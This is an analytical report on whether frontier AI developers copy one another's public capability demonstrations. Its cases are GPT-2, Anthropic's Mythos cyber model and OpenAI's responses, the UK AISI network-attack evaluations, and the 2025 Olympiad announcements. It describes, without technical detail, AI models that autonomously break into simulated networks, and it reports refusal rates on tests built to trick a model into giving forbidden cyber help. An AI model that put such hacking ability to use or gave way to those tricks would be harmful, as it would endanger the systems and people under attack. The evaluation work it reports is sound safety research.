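# Imitation races in public capability demonstrations among frontier AI developers

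## What a public capability demonstration is and how copying could be detected

In a capability demonstration, an AI developer publicly presents evidence of something its AI system can do. The evidence might be a benchmark score, a proof that others can check, samples of text, or a list of software flaws that the system found. A promise about a future model is not a demonstration. This report focuses on demonstrations by frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of ability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An imitation race between them would be a series of demonstrations in which each company responds to the previous demonstration with something bigger, earlier or less carefully checked.

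People worry about such races mainly because some of the demonstrated abilities are dangerous. A dangerous-capability demonstration shows an ability that could cause serious harm if misused, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for reporting such abilities to the US government, takes its definition from a 2023 executive order. The order covers AI that makes it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enables powerful cyberattacks, or evades human control through deception. Many of the experts interviewed for the proposal thought such definitions were too vague to use.

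A demonstration also differs from an evaluation in that the developer publishes the result. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argues that developers must test their models for dangerous capabilities, partly to keep policymakers informed. But a developer can run such a test and show the result to nobody, or only to officials. The decision to publish is the one a rival can react to.

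### Who is watching

A public demonstration reaches several audiences, and the developer wants something different from each. It wants defenders, the people who maintain and protect software, to fix their systems before attackers get the same ability. Anthropic gave this as its purpose in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from general release because of the model's skill at finding software flaws. A developer also wants governments to prepare, and probably to trust it. Anthropic briefed senior US officials before the launch, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

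Other audiences include customers, investors and potential recruits. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the same launch had "elements of a publicity stunt" ultimately aimed at customers. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned about AI systems that could design their successors, just after filing preliminary papers for stock market listings. In The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, the AI critic Gary Marcus called their talk of a slowdown "pre-IPO marketing". OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained why a new model was too risky to release, then ended by saying that the company was hiring.

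Rivals are sometimes an intended audience. Anthropic told Fortune (2025) that it was "putting pressure on all the labs" to improve AI safely. Fortune's reporter suspected that the company's openness about its model's bad behaviour might instead teach other companies to keep quiet about theirs. More often, rivals see messages meant for others. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, points out that a warning meant for defenders also lets a competitor infer that the sender may be ahead. Whatever the sender's motive, a rival that sees a warning bring in customers and press coverage has a reason to issue its own.

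### What a rival can copy

The cheapest thing to copy is the announcement. A company with suitable results on the shelf can publish them within days.

A rival can also copy the access arrangement, meaning the rules on who may use the system. It might withhold a model, release it in stages, or offer trusted access, which limits the riskier abilities to users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. Copying such restrictions can make the world safer.

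A company might also copy the research effort behind a demonstration by moving staff and computing power onto the problem its rival has just solved. This is slow, expensive and mostly invisible from outside. It is also the most worrying kind of copying, because it changes what AI can do, not just what the public knows about it.

In all three cases, imitation means a response that would not have come, or would have come in a different form or at a different time, without the rival's demonstration. Escalation is a sequence of demonstrations in which each is larger, more dangerous, produced faster or less thoroughly checked than the one it answers. A company that responds to a rival with a smaller but equally well-tested result has imitated the rival without escalating.

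Size is a poor sign of escalation, though. AI systems keep improving, so a later demonstration will usually outdo an earlier one even if no company copied another. Reduced checking, such as less outside testing or fewer days between finding a result and publishing it, is better evidence, since technical progress alone gives a company no reason to skip its tests.

### The problem of proof

When two developers make similar announcements a few days apart, the later one may have copied the earlier one. Both may also have responded to a common cause, such as a training method that reached every laboratory at about the same time. The later developer may have planned its announcement months before, or the timing may be chance. Ding, whose paper is about rivals speeding up after a warning, accepts that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's April announcement changed OpenAI's release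 schedule.

Economists call a general form of this difficulty the reflection problem. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, asked when a researcher who sees only how people behave can tell whether they influence one another. The name comes from an analogy that Manski (2006) explained in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*. Someone who knows nothing about mirrors sees a person and a mirror image move together. The image might move the person, the person might move the image, or something else might move both. Knowing some optics would help the observer tell which is true, but watching for longer would not.

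More data would not settle whether developers are copying each other, as an invented example shows. Suppose technical progress alone would lead each developer to make two demonstrations a year, and each also copies by adding half a demonstration for every one that its average rival makes. Each developer then settles at four a year, because 4 = 2 + ½ × 4. An observer would see the same number if nobody copied and technical progress alone led each developer to make four. In the simplest version of Manski's equations, behaviour settles at γ/(1 − β), where γ is each party's own drive and β is the strength of copying, and infinitely many pairs of γ and β give the same result.

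The order of two announcements doesn't establish that the later one copied the earlier, because one nearly always comes first even when there was no copying. A company that hears rumours of what its rival is about to show can also copy it and still publish earlier.

Manski lists three sources of evidence on social influence: controlled experiments, people's own statements about why they acted, and records of what they did. Nobody can randomly hide one frontier developer's announcements from another, so only statements and records of behaviour are available here. The rest of this report applies five tests to that evidence to judge whether developers copied one another.

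- Earlier plans. A pilot programme or dated roadmap from before the rival's demonstration counts against copying. It doesn't rule copying out, because a company can bring an old plan forward or enlarge it in response to a rival.
- Timing. The response has to come after the company could have known about the demonstration, and at a plausible distance. Two days is enough to copy an announcement but hardly enough to copy a year of research.
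- Likeness of content. Arbitrary details are the best evidence here. Two companies that both show off coding skill have little in common, whereas two that choose the same obscure problem or the same odd access rules have a lot.
- Stated reasons. Companies occasionally say outright that a rival prompted them. Such an admission is worth more than a denial, since few companies want to look like followers.
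- Cost to the imitator. A blog post costs almost nothing. Pulling researchers off other work is expensive, and a company seldom does it without a definite reason.

The last test adapts an idea from the study of international bargaining. *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes "costly signals", which are pledges that others can believe because breaking them would hurt whoever made them. The idea doesn't fit exactly, because a response that hurts the company shows only that something prompted it to act, which could be a cause it shares with its rival rather than the rival's demonstration.

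### How often chance alone produces a match

The timing test is the easiest to apply, but it is also easy to overrate because rivals that announce things often will sometimes follow one another by chance. Suppose a rival makes announcements at random moments, once every five weeks on average. This pace is realistic, since The Star reported in June 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing new models roughly every four to six weeks. The chance that this rival announces something in the seven days after any given event is 1 − e^(−7/35), or about 18%. With three such rivals acting independently, the chance of at least one apparent "answer" within the week is 1 − 0.82³, or about 45%.

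| Days after the event | One rival | Three rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 18% | 45% |
| 14 | 33% | 70% |
| 30 | 58% | 92% |

This result depends little on the assumption of random timing. A rival that announced a model exactly every 35 days would still do so in a given week 20% of the time. The five-week gap counts only models, so the rate of coincidence is higher if papers, benchmark results and new access programmes also count as responses.

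The same figures limit how strongly a quick response can support a claim of copying. Suppose copying always produces a response within a week, which is the assumption most favorable to detecting it. If an observer names one rival in advance and that rival responds within the week, the odds of copying as against chance rise by a factor of about 5.5 (1 divided by 0.18). If a response from any of three rivals would have counted, the factor is only 2.2. Repeated quick responses are stronger evidence, since one named rival would respond within a week to five events in a row by chance only about once in 5,000 tries. But such a run only makes chance an unlikely explanation, and a shared conference calendar could produce the same run without copying.

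### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 is an early case that illustrates the tests. GPT-2 was a language model that could write paragraphs of fairly coherent text. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. OpenAI withheld the full model, citing fake news, impersonation and spam, and released a much smaller version with a technical paper. It acknowledged that some researchers would be able to reproduce the work. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written the next day, described a largely negative reaction among academics in the field, who thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking media attention.

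Replications of GPT-2 followed within months. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, did most of the work for one in April and May. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy estimated that it took around 200 hours and €600–800, plus computing power that Google lent for free, and promised to release the model on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. Leahy dropped the plan on 13 June after discussions with other researchers. The model had turned out weak in any case, and Leahy conceded in the *Addendum* that releasing it would not have had the impact of the original. In August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published a full-size model in *OpenGPT-2*. Two master's students with no background in language modelling had built it, using cloud computing worth about $50,000. That month OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

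The evidence that the students copied OpenAI is about as strong as such evidence gets. The Brown group said openly that it built its model because OpenAI had not released its largest one, and that it wanted to give others a model to use and show how easy it was to build. The likeness is very close, including the parameter count, the name, and a training set of web pages collected, like OpenAI's, through popular Reddit links. Leahy can't have had much of an earlier plan, because he had never worked with this type of network before. The cost was significant for a student, though it would have been negligible for a large company. Timing adds almost nothing to the evidence from the other tests.

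Copying is harder to detect among companies. By August NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. This may have been escalation, but a common cause explains it about as well as copying does. GPT-2 was itself a scaled-up version of an earlier OpenAI model with less than a tenth of the parameters, and NVIDIA, as a maker of AI chips, had its own reasons to train a large model. OpenAI was hardly better placed to judge whether others were copying it. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) recall in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that before the announcement OpenAI did not know whether or how soon other laboratories would publish similar systems, and that afterwards it mostly failed to find out how far the replications had got.

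Other developers copied the caution of GPT-2's release as well as the research. Hugging Face, and the University of Washington and Allen Institute researchers behind a similar model, Grover, held back their larger versions. In its August account, OpenAI says that both explicitly adopted a staged approach like its own. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator and described it as equivalent in size to the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover, which suggests that it took its limit from them.

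Other developers also influenced OpenAI. When it released a mid-sized GPT-2 in May, it cited its belief that many others could already train a comparable model. By November, when OpenAI released the full model, other developers had already made larger ones public, though the company said it had kept to its original plan and had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers told MIT Technology Review that the replications had made withholding the model moot. The Brown release was probably the closest the episode came to escalation. Its model was no larger than the original, but Brown made it public at full size about three months before OpenAI did, without a staged release.

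Most of this would have happened eventually. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) puts the cost of training a GPT-2-class model at around $20, compared with the Brown group's $50,000. At that price someone would have built one regardless of what OpenAI announced, so the announcement can have affected only who did it in 2019 and how soon.

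## How rivals answered Anthropic's Mythos announcement

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic presented a new model and declined to release it, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic's evidence was a set of real flaws in widely used software, whereas OpenAI had offered samples of text. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that Anthropic's previous public model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found about 500 such flaws in open-source software.

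Anthropic gave three examples, all of which the maintainers had already fixed: a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security; a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video; and a group of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text. The code doesn't reveal the text, but anyone who sees the text later can check that it matches. Anthropic could therefore prove afterwards what it had known on 7 April without helping attackers in the meantime. Until the fixes appeared, though, outsiders couldn't verify most of the thousands of flaws Anthropic said it had found.

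Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, a new programme for repairing important software. Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It said it would not make the model generally available, and that it first needed safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs of models this capable.

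Google and Microsoft, which also build AI models, were among the launch partners, so at least two rivals took part in the demonstration. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks, and Axios and other outlets had written about its abilities before the launch. Rivals could therefore have begun to respond well before 7 April, which complicates the timing test. Axios had also reported that OpenAI and other large technology companies were working on models with similar abilities. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, expected rivals to release such models in six to 18 months.

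### OpenAI's announcements from February to June

OpenAI had issued its own cyber warning on 5 February, with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on OpenAI's scale of dangerous abilities (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate an attack, but was taking precautions anyway.

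One precaution was a pilot program called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find flaws in code may come from someone who has to fix them or someone who wants to exploit them, and that a model that refuses both gets in the way of honest work. OpenAI also promised $10 million in credits for defensive projects.

On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI expanded this programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. It offered the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model retrained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI also said that its code-checking tool, Codex Security, had recently helped fix more than 3,000 serious flaws. OpenAI doesn't mention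 Anthropic in the post, but it calls it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which is very likely a comment on Glasswing's chosen partners.

Outsiders connected the two announcements immediately. Willison (2026) called GPT-5.4-Cyber "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos", but admitted missing the February programme. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) acknowledged that "Anthropic envy" might explain the move, but said a safer way to release dangerous models was taking shape.

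Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed 17 organisations that had joined. Five of them were also Glasswing launch partners: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI had also given GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US and British government institutes that test AI models.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, its next general model, to the public around 23 April. On 30 April Altman announced that a special version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, would go first to "critical cyber defenders", according to AIChief's repost of a TechCrunch story, *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*. The limited preview followed on 7 May. OpenAI said in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it had trained the preview mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to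 be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

The full version came on 22 June and was more capable. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a benchmark that measures how often a model can reproduce known software flaws, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. The gain was larger on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The score there rose from 25.95% to 39.5%.

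OpenAI called its CyberGym result the highest it had measured for a single model. Mythos Preview had scored 83.1% in April, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*. According to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), Anthropic had announced its successor, Mythos 5, less than two weeks before OpenAI's update, and that model scored 83.8%.

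### What official tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the same tests on both companies' systems. The tests included separate hacking puzzles at four levels of difficulty, and simulated networks in which a model must link many steps into a complete attack. One simulation, of a company network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported in April, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it.

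AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April and later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. The table combines figures from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

| Test | Mythos Preview, first version | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level puzzles solved | 68.6% | 71.4% | – |
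| Company network completed | 3 of 10 runs | 2 of 10 runs, later given as 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 runs |
| Industrial control network completed | no | no | 3 of 10 runs |

These figures don't establish whether GPT-5.5 or the first Mythos Preview is more capable. The gap on expert puzzles is within the margin of error, and AISI's April report had put Mythos at 73%, which would reverse the order. On the company network, the two models finished five of twenty runs between them, split three to two, which is as even as possible. Even the later result, 6 runs against 3, is weak evidence of a difference. Two equally good models that finished nine of twenty runs between them would split them at least that unevenly more than a third of the time.

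The tests were also limited because the simulated networks had no active defenders and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access.

AISI took the results as a sign of a general trend. A second company reached Mythos's level of hacking skill within weeks, which should have taken much longer if that skill came from something only Anthropic knew. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks hacking skill emerges as a by-product when models get better at coding, reasoning and working without help. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* likewise reports AISI's view that the recent gains are not limited to a single family of models. On the day Mythos launched, Platformer had also attributed its dangers to general improvements rather than special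 training in hacking.

This would be a common cause, and it fits the speed of events better than copying does. Anthropic had expected a lead of at least six months, but after 23 days AISI published results showing near equality. Axios (2026) concluded in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing. Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that anyone could use the OpenAI model, and that a smaller, cheaper model did as well if its user gave it more guidance.

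Imitation can still be part of a common cause, though. Companies chose to train models to write code and work alone for hours, perhaps partly because rivals were doing so. AISI's tests measure the resulting skills, so they can't show why several companies pursued them at once.

### Did OpenAI copy the announcement?

OpenAI's announcement of 14 April is the most likely case of copying. It came one week after Anthropic's and had the same subject and audience. Like Anthropic, OpenAI mentioned defenders, vetted partners and thousands of serious flaws.

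The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI was often publishing cyber news, such as the March launch of Codex Security as a research preview, so one of its announcements was quite likely to fall within a week of Anthropic's by chance.

OpenAI also had earlier plans. Its access programme was two months old, and Axios reported, citing an unnamed source, that the company was finalising a model similar to Mythos for release through that programme. Axios added this in a later update to its 7 April story, so it doesn't prove what OpenAI had ready that day. Enterprise DNA dates the Axios report to 9 April and describes the product as a controlled way to use the existing GPT-5.3-Codex, not a new model. On either account, OpenAI was close to an announcement within days of Anthropic's.

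OpenAI's stated reason was that it expected to release more capable models over the next few months and wanted defenders to be ready. This is plausible, since GPT-5.5 arrived nine days later, but a company prompted by a rival would say the same thing. The cost test also does little to settle the question, because adapting an existing model is cheap for a frontier developer.

OpenAI would probably have announced something similar in the spring without Mythos. Anthropic may have changed only the date and the wording, particularly the argument against choosing defenders centrally, which would have had no obvious target a week earlier. That makes it a mild case of imitation.

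The June announcement looks more like an answer. By then OpenAI was claiming the top score on CyberGym, a benchmark that Anthropic had featured in its April announcement. It had also started Patch the Planet, a programme to repair open-source software, with more than 30 projects signed up. The programme's purpose resembled Glasswing's, though OpenAI stressed that there were now too few people to fix the flaws being found. CyberGym is a standard benchmark, so its use by both companies is weak evidence of a response. Overtaking Mythos 5 by 1.8 points, less than two weeks after its release, is slightly stronger evidence. OpenAI could hardly have trained a model in that time, but it could easily have chosen which result to present first.

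### Who copied whose access rules?

The dates suggest that OpenAI, rather than Anthropic, originated the restrictions on access. OpenAI had been checking users' identities since February, and it was already restricting GPT-5.4-Cyber when Altman announced the limits on GPT-5.5-Cyber. Those limits continued a policy that OpenAI had begun before Mythos, though they put Altman in an awkward position because he had criticised Anthropic. The AIChief headline presents them as a reversal.

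Anthropic first gave access to a short list of partners that it chose itself, then moved towards OpenAI's arrangement. In a footnote to its April announcement, it promised a Cyber Verification Program to which security professionals could apply. In early June it expanded access to Mythos to more than 200 companies and governments and was preparing a formal trusted-access programme, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 6 October it launched an expanded verification programme with three tiers and moved the existing Glasswing members into one of them. By then both companies let security professionals apply for graded access to models with fewer restrictions.

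Anthropic may have copied this. The footnote dates the plan to April at the latest, which rules out GPT-5.4-Cyber as its source but not OpenAI's February pilot. But both companies faced the same problem of telling defenders from attackers, and identity checks are an obvious solution. Selective access also makes commercial sense, according to Axios, because it lets a company keep dangerous abilities away from most users and still sell them. The two companies' approaches are similar in broad outline but don't share the unusual details that would suggest copying.

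Competition may have weakened Anthropic's caution. On 9 June, nine weeks after declining to release Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. GPT-5.5, which had similar hacking skill, had been publicly available for most of that time, which must have made holding back look less useful and more expensive. However, Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to release such models once it had safeguards. Fable 5 sent some risky cyber and biology questions to a weaker model, and Anthropic set these protections strictly enough to catch some legitimate security work. The release was early compared with the lead of six to 18 months that Anthropic had expected, but it is harder to say whether Anthropic would have waited longer without a rival.

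### Did the announcement change anyone's research?

OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in response to the Mythos announcement. It released the model about 16 days later, and training and testing a frontier model takes far longer than that. Even if OpenAI heard about Mythos some weeks early, it would have had time to adjust the launch but not to develop the model's abilities.

GPT-5.5-Cyber is harder to judge. In May OpenAI said it had aimed to make the model more permissive, not much more skilled. In June it called the updated version "both more permissive and more capable". OpenAI had therefore worked on improving the model at security tasks, and the updated version came 76 days after the Mythos announcement, which is enough time to train an existing model further. But OpenAI had announced on 14 April that it was tuning models for security work, so this work began no later than a week after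 the Mythos announcement and probably before it.

OpenAI's June model could equally reflect pursuit, meaning a decision to speed up research because of a rival's disclosure, or plans it already had. Records of how OpenAI moved its staff and computing power in April would show which explanation is right.

There is little sign that either company cut back on testing. If anything, outside testing became more prominent as the models became more capable. In April, OpenAI mentioned giving GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US and British government testing institutes two days after announcing it. It later reported that the US institute had worked with it on tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber before their release.

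### The "fear-based marketing" dispute

In April, Altman said that some of the safety concerns were real, but that fear was probably the best way to justify keeping control of AI in the hands of a few supposedly trustworthy people, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He compared Anthropic to a company that tells people it has built a bomb and then offers to sell them a shelter for $100 million, but only if it picks them as customers. The $100 million figure matches Glasswing's credits, although Anthropic was giving those away, at least at first.

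Anthropic's warning was accurate, but that only partly answers Altman's charge, because an accurate warning can also advertise the model, and a more alarming ability advertises it better. Maintainers had fixed the flaws that Anthropic described, and AISI confirmed that the model could do something no earlier model had done. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted Anthropic's stated reason for the restriction, which was to give the software industry time to prepare.

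Altman was also in a weak position to call warnings of danger marketing, because he and OpenAI had issued many themselves. OpenAI had publicised the cyber risks of its own model in February. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalls that in 2015 Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and that in 2023 he signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

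How much Anthropic gave up by restricting the model is a better test of its sincerity. Anthropic appears to lose revenue by not selling its best model to the public, and a company that only wanted attention could have published the warning and released the model anyway. The Decoder raises the possibility that the slow release had more to do with a shortage of computing power. If Anthropic couldn't have served many more users, it gave up little by turning them away. Graham also told Axios that the company had never formally planned to release this version to everyone. Both points make the restriction weaker evidence of sacrifice, but they don't show that Anthropic invented the danger.

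Whether rivals imitate Anthropic depends less on its motive than on what they saw happen after the announcement. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. At the time, both companies were considering selling shares to the public. A competitor could conclude that combining a warning with scarcity creates demand. Altman evidently thought so, having called the approach "incredible marketing".

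A company deciding in July how to present a dangerous ability had some political reason to do it quietly. According to Axios, the Wall Street Journal reported in April that the White House had urged Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos. By late June, US export controls barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its models. That week OpenAI released its higher-scoring cyber model with much less publicity and no comparable trouble, and it announced partnerships with governments in Europe, Asia and elsewhere. Discretion may not fully explain the difference, since Axios mentions reports that personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration had contributed to the controls.

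### From Mythos to Astra

In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the level above "High" on its scale for cyber abilities. OpenAI defines this level as the ability to find and exploit serious flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. The company delayed Astra. Within days, it gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of an older model, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

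Like Anthropic in April, OpenAI withheld a general model because of its hacking skill while helping selected defenders prepare. None of OpenAI's earlier announcements had resembled Anthropic's so closely. But OpenAI was applying its own scale, which it had already used publicly in February, and a four-month gap is too long for the timing to be evidence of imitation. Delaying a flagship model is also expensive, so this was unlikely to be purely a publicity exercise. OpenAI could have been copying Anthropic's caution or responding to alarming test results.

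OpenAI then worked on safeguards, and reported in September that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular with OpenAI, found that Astra was also much more capable, solving 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

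AISI's results of 1 December went much further. Since April it had built a series of harder simulated networks, the hardest being Zero Energy. AISI had left no deliberate way into this network, unlike in earlier simulations, and had followed many of the practices security experts recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it without human help in every run that finished.

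*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, but took a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months on the test network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

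AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI still judged that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. In under eight months, the best result in AISI's published tests had gone from three successes in ten against a weakly defended network to success in every completed run against a hardened one.

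None of this establishes that Mythos made OpenAI work faster. OpenAI had said on 14 April that it would release more capable models within months, and its later models got better at many things besides hacking. The December results do make it less likely that OpenAI exaggerated an ordinary model in its August warning in order to match Anthropic's publicity.

### Official tests as a scoreboard

AISI tests models to inform governments and defenders, but its results also let anyone compare companies, and the press used them that way from the start. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "edges out" Mythos on expert tasks, though the same article put the gap within the margin of error. Schneier wrote in a headline that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos. When the newer Mythos Preview finished six runs out of ten, the coverage compared that with three for its "rival".

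A government result is more useful to a company than its own benchmark score because the company didn't produce it, and the company has to do little beyond giving the institute access. This could lead to imitation, since a developer whose competitor has just received a good result has a reason to submit a stronger model or publish its own figures. In the spring, Mythos finished three runs, GPT-5.5 roughly matched it, and a newer Mythos finished six. That sequence is consistent with imitation, but it would also appear if neither company cared about the ranking, because an institute that tracks progress would test new versions anyway.

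Official tests can also ease competition. Anthropic's April announcement implied a long lead, but AISI's comparison corrected that impression within weeks. AISI published its scores together with the limits of its simulations, and companies have less reason to emphasise such limits. A developer with a credible result from a government institute also has less need to prove its model's abilities with a spectacular demonstration. AISI's results probably both intensified and eased competition in 2026, though no company has said that a test result led it to change its research.

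Zero Energy has so far produced results for only one developer. AISI says it expects to test models from other laboratories, and readers will compare those results with OpenAI's. Since GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run, a rival could outdo it on that network only by doing the job faster or for less than $168.

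## Competing announcements in mathematics and cryptography

Mathematics gives clearer evidence than cybersecurity. Outsiders couldn't check most of the software flaws that Anthropic said it had found in April 2026, and they had to guess why OpenAI announced a cyber model a week later. In mathematics, experts can check a published proof, and a computer can check one written in a formal language. The announcements have exact dates and sometimes exact times. The companies have been fairly open about why they attempted particular problems, perhaps because solving a famous problem is a respectable goal.

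Most of this mathematics isn't dangerous in itself. A theorem about idealised fluids, for example, doesn't help an attacker. Code-breaking is dangerous because encryption and digital signatures depend on problems that attackers can't solve in practice. The harmless cases still show how quickly a developer can redirect its staff and computers to something a rival seems to have done, although a developer might be more careful with a dangerous ability.

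### The 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six problems worth seven points each. The 2025 contest took place in Australia in July. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, both reached the gold-medal standard, but only Google had officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). They were the first to reach that standard with AI, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025).

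Harmonic, a smaller AI company that took part, said the IMO Board had asked the companies involved to hold their results until 28 July, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. OpenAI published on 19 July. In *IMO 2025* (2025), a volunteer grader complains that the first company announced its results within an hour of the students receiving their medals.

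Willison collected the two companies' statements in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that an IMO board member had asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony, that it had done so, and that nobody had requested a later date. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that his company had held back out of respect for the Board's original request. He said the Board had wanted laboratories to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their due acclaim.

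Both statements may be true. The 28 July date was given to the companies that took part. OpenAI hadn't, so it was free to publish before them. Brown said the IMO had invited OpenAI about two months earlier to a version of the contest in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language.

Google DeepMind had prepared its announcement for 28 July, but after OpenAI's post it moved the date forward to 21 July with the organisers' permission. This is a very limited kind of imitation, because OpenAI's announcement affected when Google published but can't have changed the result, which Google already had. Harmonic kept to 28 July, so a company in the same position could wait.

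The two companies each scored 35 out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth. This match is weak evidence of copying, because the sixth problem is designed to be the hardest, and only 6 of the 630 human contestants got full marks on it.

The hurry damaged the checking. *IMO 2025* reports that at a dinner straight after the closing ceremony, employees of another AI company took laptops to graders and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot. Another grader describes similar scenes in *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* and explains why the contest doesn't work this way. Graders normally use confidential marking schemes, hear from team leaders and compare notes to keep the marks consistent. No formal agreement governed the AI entries.

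Hassabis said that IMO coordinators had officially graded and certified Google's results. *IMO 2025* calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", since consulting a few graders is very different from going through the people who ran the contest. OpenAI and Google both published their solutions, and readers who went through some of them in the discussion below the second grader's post thought they were complete proofs, though OpenAI's were oddly written. One reader was more worried about the prompts, because even a small hint can make an Olympiad problem much easier. As far as the participants knew, neither company had posted its prompts.

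### Did the rules change for 2026?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) did not change its permanent rules after OpenAI's announcement. The General Regulations in force in June 2026, set out on the IMO's *Regulations* (2025) page, date from 16 July 2025, three days before the announcement. Separate Annual Regulations take precedence over them, so the organisers could have tightened the arrangements for AI without changing the General Regulations.

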